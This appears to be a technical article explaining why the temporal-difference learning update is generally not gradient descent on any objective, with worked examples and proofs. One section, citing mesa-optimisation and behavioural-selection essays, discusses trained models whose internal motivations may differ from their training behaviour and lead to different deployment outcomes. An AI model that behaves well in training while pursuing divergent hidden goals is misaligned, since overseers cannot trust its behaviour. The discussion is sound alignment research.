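# Temporal-difference learning as an update rule without an objective function

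## What does a temporal-difference learner do, and what would it mean for it to have an objective?

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A TD method estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects that estimate by comparing it with the one it makes a step later. Q-learning, the best-known TD method, uses this approach to estimate how good each available action is. Combined with deep neural networks, it has outperformed people at several difficult tasks.

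In most machine learning, someone writes down a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model is doing, and the training procedure repeatedly moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the loss also serves as a short description of what the training is for. TD code also has an error, a gradient and a step size, but its updates are not, in general, gradient descent on any function. This affects where the learning ends up and how far anyone can say what a TD learner's objective is.

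### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts γᵏ times its face value. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

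V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Suppose a delivery robot travels in a loop from a depot A to a road B to a customer C and back to A. In each place it can move on or stay put. It receives a reward of 1 when it moves on from C and 0 otherwise. Let the discount factor γ be ½ and let the policy be "always move on". Starting from C, the robot receives 1 immediately and again every three steps, so V(C) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7. Starting from B, the same rewards come one step later and count half as much, so V(B) = 4/7. From A they come another step later, so V(A) = 2/7.

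There is a way to get these numbers without adding up an endless series. The value of a state is the reward for leaving it plus the discounted value of wherever the robot lands, and this is the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s,s′) V^π(s′)

Here R(s) is the expected reward on leaving s under the policy, P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. For the robot, this gives V(A) = ½V(B), V(B) = ½V(C) and V(C) = 1 + ½V(A). The value function is the unique solution, as *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes in its statement of the problem.

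The equations are easy to solve by hand when there are three states and the probabilities are known. A learner usually has neither R nor P. It observes one transition at a time, and there may be far too many states to store their values in a table.

### From final outcomes to successive predictions

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, came to the TD rule from ordinary supervised learning. A learner makes a series of predictions p₁, p₂, …, pₘ of some outcome z that arrives only at the end, such as whether it rains on Saturday. The standard supervised rule changes the parameters θ by

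Δθₜ = α(z − pₜ)∇pₜ

where α is a small step size and ∇pₜ is the vector of partial derivatives of the prediction with respect to the parameters. Nothing can happen until z is known. But the error z − pₜ is also the sum of all the changes of prediction in between: (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − pₘ). So the learner can compute a part of the correction from each change as it occurs, crediting the change to all earlier predictions alike. If it holds the parameters fixed during the sequence and adds the accumulated corrections at the end, they move exactly as far as under the supervised rule.

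Sutton then let the credit fade, multiplying it by λᵏ for a prediction made k steps earlier. With λ = 1 the supervised rule comes back. With λ = 0 only the latest prediction changes, and the result is TD(0):

Δθₜ = α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)∇pₜ

TD(0) differs from the supervised rule only in that it uses the next prediction as its target instead of the outcome. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, TD(0) raises the forecast for days like Monday, whether or not it rains on Saturday.

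Using a guess in place of the truth sounds like a loss of information. Sutton's answer was a board game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, passes from there into one that experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A supervised learner files the unfamiliar position under wins. A TD learner files it with the bad position it led to, which is the better judgement unless the bad position has some special connection with the new one. (Sutton concedes that case: if the bad position always wins when the new one precedes it, TD can do worse.)

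In an experiment in the same paper, Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten random walks on a line of five states, and used each method to estimate the probability that a walk would leave on the right. When each method went over its training set until the estimates stopped changing, TD(0) had the smallest error against the true probabilities and the supervised rule had the largest, even though the supervised rule minimises error on the training data. When the methods saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3 rather than 0, because TD(0) is slow to pass information back along a sequence.

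The paper also extends the rule from a single final outcome to quantities that build up along the way. With discounted rewards, and one table entry per state, TD(0) takes its modern form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, usually written δ, and r + γV(s′) is the target. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another current estimate is called bootstrapping, a term Sutton already used in 1988.

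If the robot starts with all estimates at zero and α = ½, only V(C) changes on the first lap, to ½. On the second lap, B's target is ½ × ½, so V(B) rises to 1/8, and V(C) rises to ¾. The depot's estimate, V(A), first changes on the third lap, to 1/32. The estimates keep rising towards 2/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 8/7 for C.

For larger problems a parametric function V(s; θ), such as a neural network, replaces the table, and the rule becomes

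θ ← θ + α δ ∇V(s; θ), with δ = r + γV(s′; θ) − V(s; θ)

The table is the special case with one parameter per state.

### The term that TD leaves out

The natural comparison is with the Monte Carlo method, which waits until all the rewards are in, adds them up into the discounted return G, and then updates:

θ ← θ + α[G − V(s; θ)]∇V(s; θ)

This is a step down the gradient of ½(G − V(s; θ))². The return G comes from the environment and does not depend on θ, so only V(s; θ) needs differentiating. Averaged over many returns, the squared error equals (V^π(s) − V(s; θ))² plus the variance of G, which does not depend on θ. Monte Carlo learning therefore has an objective in the full sense, which is the squared gap between estimated and true values, averaged over the states in the data.

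The same calculation goes differently for TD. In ½δ² the parameters appear twice, in the prediction and again in the target, and the negative gradient is

δ[∇V(s; θ) − γ∇V(s′; θ)]

TD keeps the first term and drops −γδ∇V(s′; θ). The step is called a semi-gradient because it differentiates the current estimate but treats the target as a constant. In *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, Lee and He (2019) identify the corresponding omission for a closely related loss, the squared Bellman residual, which uses an average over next states instead of the single observed one.

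The robot's first departure from C shows what the missing term would do. All estimates are zero, so δ = 1, and TD raises V(C) by α. A step down the true gradient of ½δ² would also lower V(A) by α/2, since lowering the target is one way to shrink the gap between a prediction and its target. But a parcel dropped at C is not evidence that the depot is worth less, which is one intuitive reason for leaving the term out.

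In 1988 Sutton presented TD as a form of gradient descent. Differentiating the squared difference between the prediction and the expected outcome gives a step proportional to (E[z] − pₜ)∇pₜ. The expected outcome is unknown, so Sutton replaced it with the next prediction. This substitution comes after the differentiation, and the next prediction depends on the parameters while E[z] does not, so the resulting expression is no longer the derivative of the original error. Lee and He go further and say that it does not match the gradient of any other objective either. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* states more carefully that the expected update need not be the gradient of a fixed objective. The more careful claim is correct because there are exceptions, and the next section proves both the rule and the exceptions.

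### A loss that changes at every step

TD does follow a gradient at each single step. Give the target its own copy of the parameters, θ′, and hold that copy still:

L(θ; θ′) = ½ E[(E[r + γV(s′; θ′) | s] − V(s; θ))²]

Lee and He describe ordinary TD as a loop: copy the current θ into θ′, take one sampled gradient step on L with respect to θ alone, and repeat. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023) base their whole analysis in *TD Convergence* on the same two-argument function. They place TD at one end of a range, with a single gradient step between copies. Fitted value iteration is at the other end and minimises L completely before each copy. Deep-learning methods that hold a "target network" fixed for many steps fall in between.

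L is not an objective in the ordinary sense, because an ordinary objective J(θ) has one argument and stays fixed while the learner descends it. In the robot example, if every estimate starts at zero and the three places are weighted equally, the targets are 0, 0 and 1, and L is 1/6. Setting V(C) = 1 reduces L to zero, its minimum. Copying the estimates into the target then changes B's target to ½ and raises L to 1/24, although no estimate has moved. Each round therefore brings a new function with a new minimum. The rounds converge on the true values in this example, but the form of L does not guarantee this. Asadi and colleagues note that no fixed function J(θ) has the TD update as its gradient.

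### Learning which action to take

So far the policy has been fixed. To improve it, a learner estimates action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the robot at the depot, moving on is worth 2/7. Staying put for one step earns nothing and leaves the robot at the depot, so staying is worth ½ × 2/7 = 1/7.

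Two TD rules for action values recur throughout the subject. Sarsa takes its name from the five items it uses, state, action, reward, next state and next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning replaces the action a′ that the learner actually took next with the best one by current estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa evaluates the policy that generates the data, including its exploratory mistakes. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy, though the learner may be following a different one. The difference matters on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. If the learner takes a random action a tenth of the time, Q-learning learns the values of the edge route, and the learner occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training.

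### The expected update in matrix form

Single updates are noisy, so the theory works with their average. The expected update at θ is

g(θ) = E[δ ∇V(s; θ)]

averaged over the states and transitions in the data. One can picture it as an arrow at every point of parameter space. When α is small, the parameters stay close to a path that follows the arrows, the solution of dθ/dt = g(θ), and proofs of convergence such as Lee and He's study that equation in place of the noisy algorithm.

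The arrows take a simple form when the estimate is linear, V(s; θ) = φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a list of numerical features of the state. The notation from here on is as follows. Φ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, with linearly independent columns. P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, R the vector of expected rewards, and D the diagonal matrix that holds the share d(s) of the data that comes from each state. Putting these into the definition gives g(θ) = ΦᵀD(R + γPΦθ − Φθ), or

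g(θ) = b − Aθ, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDR

Learning is on-policy if the shares in D are those that the evaluated policy produces in the long run, and off-policy otherwise. Q-learning does not reduce to a single A, because the best next action can change as θ changes.

For the robot with a table, Φ is the identity matrix and each place supplies a third of the data:

| A × 3 | depot | road | customer |
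|---|---|---|---|
| depot | 1 | −½ | 0 |
| road | 0 | 1 | −½ |
| customer | −½ | 0 | 1 |

The vector b is (0, 0, 1/3), and solving Aθ = b gives 2/7, 4/7 and 8/7. One parameter would also be enough if the features of the three places were 1, 2 and 4. The matrix A is then the single number 14/3, b is 4/3, and θ = 2/7 reproduces all three values. But every correction at C would then also change the estimates for places A and B.

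### Three questions in one

The question "What does a TD learner optimise?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the update rule has a function J(θ) such that g(θ) = −∇J(θ) everywhere. The second is where the parameters settle, meaning which values of θ make the expected update zero and whether learning reaches them. The third is what the trained policy's behaviour brings about, including in situations absent from training.

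Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. TD on the robot's loop converges to the true values, although the asymmetric matrix above rules out any J, as the next section shows. An update with g(θ) = θ is gradient descent on J(θ) = −½θ², but it diverges. A Monte Carlo learner on the same loop descends an objective and reaches the same values as the TD learner. If the two robots' action values also agree, they will make the same choices from then on, and nobody could tell from watching them which one had been descending a loss.

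People who want to know what an AI system is aiming at begin with the gradient largely because the usual argument begins there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained models that are themselves optimisers, and asks how such a model's objective will differ from the loss function used to train it. That comparison requires a loss function. Supervised learning has one, written in the code, and it is a reasonable first guess at what the model will do. For TD learning, the obvious candidate is prediction error, but saying that TD learning minimises this error misdescribes the update. There is still a reward function, and one can judge a policy by the reward it collects, but there may be no quantity that the parameter changes themselves are reducing.

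Other writers start from rewarded behaviour instead of a loss function. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens whichever patterns inside a network led to rewarded actions. Some of these patterns count as "motivations" because they favour actions expected to lead to a certain result, but a network can have them without having a coherent long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. If that is right, even a complete account of the update rule would not fully determine what the policy aims at.

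The omitted gradient term resembles the "stop-gradients" discussed in the essay *Partial Agency*, where a system optimises through one channel of influence and disregards another. The essay's main example is the Nash equilibrium. A player's strategy affects the payoff both directly and through the other players' knowledge of it, and in equilibrium each player does as well as possible through the direct channel with the other held fixed. In L(θ; θ′), the target is the neglected channel. The hope is that a predictor designed this way will fit its predictions to the world without any pressure to change the world to match them. But the essay warns that a model could respond in this short-sighted way throughout training and still have less short-sighted values internally.

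## Why is the TD update not the gradient of any function?

Calculus provides a test for whether an update rule has an objective. The test requires only the update itself, so there is no need to search through candidate functions.

### The symmetry test

Suppose that an objective J exists, so that g(θ) = −∇J(θ). The i-th component of the update is then gᵢ = −∂J/∂θᵢ, and differentiating it with respect to another parameter θⱼ gives −∂²J/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ. Starting from gⱼ and differentiating with respect to θᵢ gives the same second derivative in the opposite order. For a smooth function the order makes no difference, so every gradient satisfies

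∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ for all i and j

These partial derivatives form the Jacobian matrix of g, which must be symmetric for g to be a gradient. If even one pair of entries that should match is unequal at a single point, g is not the gradient of any function J.

Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric throughout parameter space, then g is the negative gradient of J(θ) = −∫₀¹ g(tθ)·θ dt. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) prove that symmetry is necessary for updates that act on whole functions instead of finite lists of parameters, and take the converse from a 1964 book by M. M. Vainberg.

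Another way to picture the test is to walk through parameter space and add up the component of g along the path. If g = −∇J, the total equals the drop in J from start to end, so it must be zero on any closed loop. If it is not zero, a walker can go round the loop and return to the starting point despite having descended overall. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with one of M. C. Escher's impossible staircases.

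### From one transition to the average

Take a linear estimate and a single transition, from a state with features φ to a state with features φ′. TD moves the parameters along δφ, where δ = r + γφ′ᵀθ − φᵀθ. The derivative of the j-th component of this step with respect to θᵢ is

(γφ′ᵢ − φᵢ)φⱼ

and exchanging i and j gives (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)φᵢ. The products φᵢφⱼ match. What remains is γφ′ᵢφⱼ on one side and γφ′ⱼφᵢ on the other, and these agree for every pair only if φ′ is a multiple of φ. With a table, every transition to a different state therefore fails the test.

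Maei's doctoral thesis, *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (2011), gives this proof and credits the argument to Barnard (1993). Maei also warns that the proof shows only that linear TD is not true gradient descent, not that it diverges. With on-policy data, linear TD is guaranteed to converge.

There is a gap between this result and the question about objectives, because an objective concerns the expected update. Many asymmetric steps can have a symmetric average. For the expected update g(θ) = b − Aθ the Jacobian is −A, so the test asks whether A is symmetric. Multiplying out its definition gives

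A = ΦᵀDΦ − γΦᵀDPΦ

The first term is always symmetric, so when γ is above zero, the expected update of linear TD is a gradient exactly when ΦᵀDPΦ is symmetric. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, similarly observe that the expected update is a matrix times the difference between the parameters and the fixed point, and that this matrix is not always symmetric.

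For a table, Φ drops out and the condition applies to DP alone. Its entry d(s)P(s,s′) is the share of all observed transitions that go from s to s′. Tabular TD therefore has an objective only if, for every pair of states, the data contain as many transitions from s to s′ as from s′ to s. Summing this condition over s shows that tabular TD also has no objective unless d is the state distribution that the policy itself produces in the long run.

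The argument changes little for neural networks. Differentiating the expected update of a nonlinear estimate adds one term, the average of δ times the matrix of second derivatives of V(s; θ), which is symmetric. The rest has the same form as before, with the gradients ∇V(s; θ) in place of the feature vectors, so the bootstrapped term is again the only possible source of asymmetry. Even in the limit of infinitely wide two-layer networks, *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* derives an equation that looks like a gradient flow but is not the flow of the loss obtained by setting target and prediction equal, because the derivative acts only on the prediction.

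### A cycle of three states

The smallest clear failure is a deterministic cycle 1→2→3→1 with no rewards. Let γ = 0.9 and give each state its own estimate. Each state supplies a third of the data, so the expected update is

g₁ = (0.9V₂ − V₁)/3
g₂ = (0.9V₃ − V₂)/3
g₃ = (0.9V₁ − V₃)/3

The true values are all zero, and g is zero only at those values. If g were the gradient of a function, ∂g₁/∂V₂ and ∂g₂/∂V₁ would be equal, but the first is 0.3 and the second is 0. The estimate for state 2 affects the correction at state 1 because state 2 comes next, while the estimate for state 1 has no direct effect on the correction at state 2.

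The walk round a loop gives the same answer. Hold V₃ at zero and go round the unit square in V₁ and V₂, starting at (0, 0) and passing through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1):

| Side of the square | Total of g along it |
|---|---|
| V₁ from 0 to 1, with V₂ = 0 | −1/6 |
| V₂ from 0 to 1, with V₁ = 1 | −1/6 |
| V₁ from 1 to 0, with V₂ = 1 | 1/6 − 0.3 |
| V₂ from 1 to 0, with V₁ = 0 | 1/6 |

The update sums to −0.3 around the loop, whereas a gradient would sum to 0. Going around in the opposite direction gives +0.3. An objective whose gradient matched the update would have to be 0.3 lower at the starting point after each lap in the original direction, which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point.

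The Jacobian's eigenvalues are −0.033 and about −0.48 ± 0.26i. A real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so the complex pair is a third proof that no objective exists. The asymmetry also affects how the estimates move under dV/dt = g(V). The average of the three estimates shrinks slowly, at a rate set by the real eigenvalue, while the complex pair makes the differences between them spiral towards zero. An overestimate at state 1 passes to state 3, then to state 2, and then back to state 1.

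Gradient descent on a quadratic function never spirals, but TD's spiral in this example is small. One full turn takes about 24 units of time, and by then the differences between the estimates have shrunk by a factor of more than 100,000. A plot of the three estimates would show them drawing together quickly and then falling slowly to zero, with hardly any sign of rotation. The estimates still reach the true values, as they do on the robot's loop.

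Rewards would not change this, because they enter only through b, which disappears when we differentiate. The delivery robot from the previous section travels around the same cycle with γ = ½, and its cross-derivatives are 1/6 and 0.

### What Q-learning adds

If each state has only one action, the maximum in the Q-learning target is over a single value, so the rule reduces to TD(0), as Bertsekas (1995) points out in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*. The three-state cycle is therefore also a counterexample for Q-learning, without modification.

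Giving the robot a choice of actions adds another asymmetry. Suppose the robot at the depot, A, can move on or stay, and moving has the higher estimate. The target for staying is ½ max Q(A, a), which currently equals ½Q(A, move), so the update for staying has a positive cross-derivative with respect to Q(A, move). The update for moving depends on the best estimate at the road, B, but not on Q(A, stay), so its cross-derivative with respect to Q(A, stay) is zero.

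The same argument applies beyond the robot example, to any state where the data contain at least two actions and one of them can lead to a state where the episode continues. In the region of parameter space where this action's estimate is lower than another's, its update depends on the best estimate in the next state. No other update depends on this action's estimate, because it is not the maximum in its state. Tabular Q-learning with γ above zero therefore has no objective whenever the data include such a state, even if every move in the environment can be undone.

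The maximum also makes the expected update piecewise linear. As long as the same action stays best in each state, Q-learning is linear TD for one fixed greedy policy. When the best action in some state changes, the update enters a region with a different matrix. The update can be a gradient only if the matrix in every region is symmetric, and by the argument above they cannot all be.

The way the data are collected can also keep the update from being a gradient. A Q-learner or a Sarsa learner usually acts on its current estimates, so the shares d depend on θ. For a table, this adds a term to ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ equal to the average TD error at entry i times the rate at which the share of entry i changes with θⱼ, and this term need not be symmetric. If the learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random ones, its behaviour can switch abruptly when two estimates cross, which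 makes the expected update jump. No differentiable function has a gradient that jumps in this way. A Monte Carlo learner that improves its policy as it learns also changes the distribution over which it averages its errors, so bootstrapping is not the cause of this part of the problem.

### Cases that pass the test

Only the term γΦᵀDPΦ can make the matrix in linear TD's expected update asymmetric, so the expected update is a gradient whenever this term is zero or symmetric. If γ = 0, the term is zero, the learner predicts only the immediate reward, and the rule is ordinary least-squares regression.

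The TD update always has an objective when the learner has one parameter, because a matrix with a single entry is symmetric. For the one-parameter version of the robot, the objective is J(θ) = (7/3)θ² − (4/3)θ. Adding a second, constant feature keeps A symmetric if the data are on-policy, because both off-diagonal entries then equal (1 − γ) times the average of the other feature.

An example from Bertsekas shows that such an objective can be a poor one. A process counts down from state 50 to state 0, with no discounting. The learner estimates the remaining cost from state i as i·w, where w is a single weight. The step out of state 50 costs −49 and every other step costs 1, so the true remaining cost is i for states 1 to 49 and 0 for state 50. TD(1) settles at w ≈ 0.94, which fits every state well except state 50. TD(0) settles at w ≈ −0.96, which has the wrong sign.

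TD(0) does descend a function here. Over a complete run with small step sizes, it moves w in proportion to Σ i(cᵢ − w), where cᵢ is the cost of the step out of state i. This sum is the negative gradient of ½ Σ i(cᵢ − w)², which measures the squared error between w and the cost of each step, weighting the step out of state 50 fifty times as much as the step out of state 1. With off-policy training, a one-parameter objective can curve downwards, and descending it then sends the weight to infinity.

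TD(1) follows a gradient with any number of parameters if the data come from a fixed policy, because its updates add up to those of the supervised rule, which does gradient descent on a squared error. When λ is below 1, Bertsekas describes TD(λ) as a gradient method with error terms added to its direction. These terms depend on the weights and on λ, and they typically do not vanish at the point where TD(1) converges unless the learner uses a table.

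Using several rewards before bootstrapping moves TD partway towards this exception. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, show that using k rewards before the bootstrapped estimate replaces γP by (γP)ᵏ in the expected update. Since γᵏ shrinks as k grows, the asymmetry fades. The change is less regular in the three-state cycle, where two-step targets turn the unequal pair into 0 and 0.27, reversing the rotation. With three-step targets, the asymmetry disappears completely because each state bootstraps from itself.

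### Reversible chains

The remaining exception is the most interesting, because it covers one-step TD with any number of parameters and any smooth approximator. A Markov chain is reversible if its long-run state distribution d satisfies

d(s)P(s,s′) = d(s′)P(s′,s) for all s and s′

In a long recording of such a chain, each transition occurs as often as its reverse, so the statistics are the same forwards and backwards. This is the condition for a table to pass the symmetry test, and it also makes ΦᵀDPΦ symmetric for every choice of features. A step from s to s′ contributes φφ′ᵀ, which is generally asymmetric, but the equally frequent reverse step contributes its transpose, φ′φᵀ, and the sum of the two is symmetric.

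Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, identifies the function that TD descends in this case. Let f = V_θ − V^π be the error of the current estimate, state by state. There are two ways to measure its size:

‖f‖²_D = Σ d(s) f(s)²

‖f‖²_Dir = ½ Σ d(s)P(s,s′)[f(s′) − f(s)]²

The first is the ordinary mean squared value error. The second is the squared Dirichlet norm, which measures how much the error changes from one state to the next. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the Dirichlet norm of the error is zero. Ollivier's theorem is that for a reversible chain with on-policy data

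g(θ) = −½∇[γ‖f‖²_Dir + (1 − γ)‖f‖²_D]

The proof is short. The expected update is the sum over states of d(s)∇V_θ(s) times the average TD error at s. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so their own average TD error is zero, and subtracting it leaves γPf − f. Since V^π does not depend on θ, ∇V_θ equals ∇f. The update is therefore

g(θ) = Σ d(s)∇f(s)[γPf − f](s)

Next, we can write f − γPf as γ(f − Pf) + (1 − γ)f. The second part contributes −(1 − γ) Σ d(s)f(s)∇f(s), which is −½(1 − γ) times the gradient of ‖f‖²_D. This step does not use reversibility.

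The first part does. Expanding the square in the Dirichlet norm, and using the fact that d is the long-run distribution, gives

‖f‖²_Dir = Σ d(s)f(s)[f − Pf](s)

Here f appears twice, so the gradient has two terms. The first comes from differentiating f(s), and TD computes only this term. The second comes from differentiating f − Pf, which includes the estimate at the next state. For a reversible chain the two terms are equal, because exchanging s and s′ leaves the sum unchanged. TD therefore computes exactly half the gradient, which proves the theorem.

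The proof does not assume that V_θ is linear in θ. Ollivier concludes that on a reversible chain, nonlinear TD will usually reach a local minimum of the mixed norm. If V_θ is linear, the function being minimized is quadratic and the minimum is global. On a chain that is not reversible, nonlinear TD can diverge even with on-policy data.

A small change to the three-state example illustrates the theorem. If the process instead moves from each state to either of the other two with probability ½ each, both cross-derivatives become 0.15, halfway between the earlier 0.3 and 0. The eigenvalues become −0.033 and −0.48 (twice). Their real parts are the same as before, but they have no imaginary parts, so the estimates approach zero without spiralling.

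The objective in this example also explains why the average shrinks so slowly. Raising one of the three estimates from 0 to 1 makes the objective 1/6. Raising all three to 1 makes it only 0.05, because the Dirichlet part is zero when all three errors are equal and the other part has a weight of 1 − γ.

Unlike the squared TD error and the Bellman residual, this function involves the true value function, so a program could not evaluate it as a loss during training. TD still follows its gradient, using only sampled rewards and transitions.

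Whether this function is a good one to descend depends on what the estimates are for. An agent choosing between neighbouring states needs the differences between their values more than the values themselves. Ollivier shows that the Dirichlet norm also controls the bias of approximate policy gradients, which are used to adjust the policy directly. With γ = 1 and the average reward subtracted from each reward, TD on a reversible chain descends the Dirichlet norm alone, and twice the squared norm is the mean squared error in the estimated advantage of moving to each next state.

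However, a large error can have a small Dirichlet norm. For a random walk round a ring of 100 states, an error that rises and falls once round the ring has a squared Dirichlet norm about 1/500 of its ordinary squared norm. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar problem in practice. In environments divided by walls, TD overestimated regions with true values at or near zero, because high values leaked across from the other side. To explain this, the paper cites Ollivier's function and notes that its Dirichlet part does not distinguish between functions that differ by a constant.

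### How rare reversible policies are

Ollivier calls reversibility quite restrictive for reinforcement learning. It implies that any move can be undone with some probability, which excludes falling off a cliff or capturing a piece in chess. It also depends on both the policy and the environment, so inspecting the policy alone is generally not enough to verify it.

The theorem applies most naturally to navigation, where the agent picks its next state from a set of neighbours and can always go back. A walk on an undirected graph that chooses among neighbours at random is a reversible chain, and it spends time at each node in proportion to the node's number of neighbours. Standard constructions such as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm give reversible walks with any desired long-run distribution.

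TD can lack an objective even when every move can be undone. Suppose a walker on the three-state cycle goes forwards with probability 0.9 and backwards with probability 0.1. The cross-derivatives are then 0.27 and 0.03, so TD has no objective. A net flow in one direction makes the cross-derivatives unequal, and goal-directed policies tend to produce such a flow. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the chain is reversible only if the agent ends up staying in one state or alternating between two.

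The TD update is not a gradient even for the random walk in Sutton's 1988 experiment, where steps to the left and right are equally likely. Every walk starts in the middle of the five states and ends when it leaves the line, so on average it visits the states 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. It therefore steps from the middle state to each neighbour an average of 1.5 times, but from each neighbour back to the middle only once. The difference arises because each new walk restarts in the middle.

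Brandfonbrener and Bruna measure how far a chain is from reversible with a reversibility coefficient. They split the tabular matrix A into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part K, which causes the spinning, and define the coefficient as the smallest value of (‖Sv‖² + ‖Av‖²)/‖Kv‖² over all nonzero vectors v. It is infinite for a reversible chain and about 7.9 for the deterministic three-state cycle with γ = 0.9. They prove that nonlinear TD still converges to the true values if this coefficient exceeds a measure of how unevenly the approximator responds to corrections in different directions.

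Ollivier works out what it would take to recover an objective for chains that are not reversible by adding the missing half of the gradient to the update. The extra term contains differences between the true values of successive states, which the learner is still trying to find. Estimating these differences would require sampling transitions backwards, from a state to the states that led to it, along with the rewards on the way, which an ordinary learner cannot do. Liu and Olshevsky show that the mixed norm is still useful for these chains, although TD no longer follows its gradient.

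## Is there some other function that TD learning steadily reduces?

TD has no objective on the three-state cycle, yet its estimates reach the true values from any starting point. A Lyapunov function can describe this kind of progress. It is a scalar function that falls along every path of a system, whether or not the system follows the function's gradient. On-policy linear TD has many Lyapunov functions, and some of them closely resemble objectives.

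### The distance to the fixed point

Let θ* be the TD fixed point, the parameters at which the expected update is zero. Since b = Aθ*, the expected update is g(θ) = −A(θ − θ*). Along the path dθ/dt = g(θ), the squared distance to θ* therefore changes at the rate

d/dt ‖θ − θ*‖² = −2(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*)

The distance always shrinks if the matrix A is positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero vector x. The matrix does not have to be symmetric.

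Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that A is positive definite when the data are on-policy. Let f = Φx be the change in the value estimates that x produces. Then

xᵀAx = ‖f‖²_D − γ Σ d(s)f(s)[Pf](s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ‖f‖_D‖Pf‖_D. The vector Pf replaces each state's entry with an average over its next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so ‖Pf‖²_D is at most the average of f² over the next states. With on-policy data, the next states have the same distribution d as the present ones, and this average is just ‖f‖²_D. It follows that

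xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖f‖²_D

which is positive because the features are linearly independent and the policy visits every state. With off-policy data the next states can be concentrated where f is large, and the argument fails.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) gets the same result by summing the rows and columns of D(I − γP). The diagonal entries of this matrix are positive and the others are zero or negative. The row for state s sums to (1 − γ)d(s), and the column for s has the same sum when the data is on-policy. If we add the matrix to its transpose, each diagonal entry therefore exceeds the combined magnitude of the other entries in its row, so D(I − γP) is positive definite.

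The argument above covers only the expected update. For the noisy algorithm, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use a general stochastic approximation theorem to show that linear TD converges to θ* with probability one, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) turns the inequality above into explicit error bounds, with an analysis that closely follows the standard one for stochastic gradient descent. The bound has a factor of 1 − γ in its denominator, so a discount factor of 0.99 makes it 100 times larger.

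The distance that shrinks is between parameters, however, and the value estimates can get worse while it shrinks. An example is the three-state cycle with γ = 0.9 and no rewards, with the estimate for state 3 held at its true value of zero. If V₁ = θ₁ and V₂ = θ₂/10, V₂ learns a hundred times more slowly than V₁. When V₁ starts at 0.45 and V₂ at 1, the target for state 1 starts at 0.9, so V₁ rises away from its true value of zero and comes down only as V₂ does. After 6 units of time, the squared distance in parameters has fallen from 100.2 to 96.8, but the mean squared value error has risen from 0.40 to 0.55.

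### Gradient splitting

Liu and Olshevsky found an exact formula for the speed at which the distance shrinks. With on-policy data,

(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*) = (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²_D + γ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²_Dir

This quantity, F(θ), is the mixed norm from Ollivier's theorem with the TD fixed point in place of the true values. The formula holds even if the chain is not reversible. The squared distance falls at the rate 2F(θ). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's inequality keeps the (1 − γ) term and drops the Dirichlet term.

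Liu and Olshevsky call the relation between TD and F a gradient splitting. A linear update −B(θ − θ*) splits the gradient of the quadratic (θ − θ*)ᵀM(θ − θ*), where M is symmetric, if B + Bᵀ = 2M. Each pair of entries mirrored across the diagonal then has the same total in B as in M, but B may divide that total unevenly. On the full three-state cycle, TD's pair of −0.3 and 0 becomes −0.15 and −0.15 in M.

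The uneven division does not affect progress towards θ*. A splitting has the same component towards θ* as half the true gradient step, because the difference between the two steps is perpendicular to that direction. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent use only this component, so they apply to TD almost unchanged.

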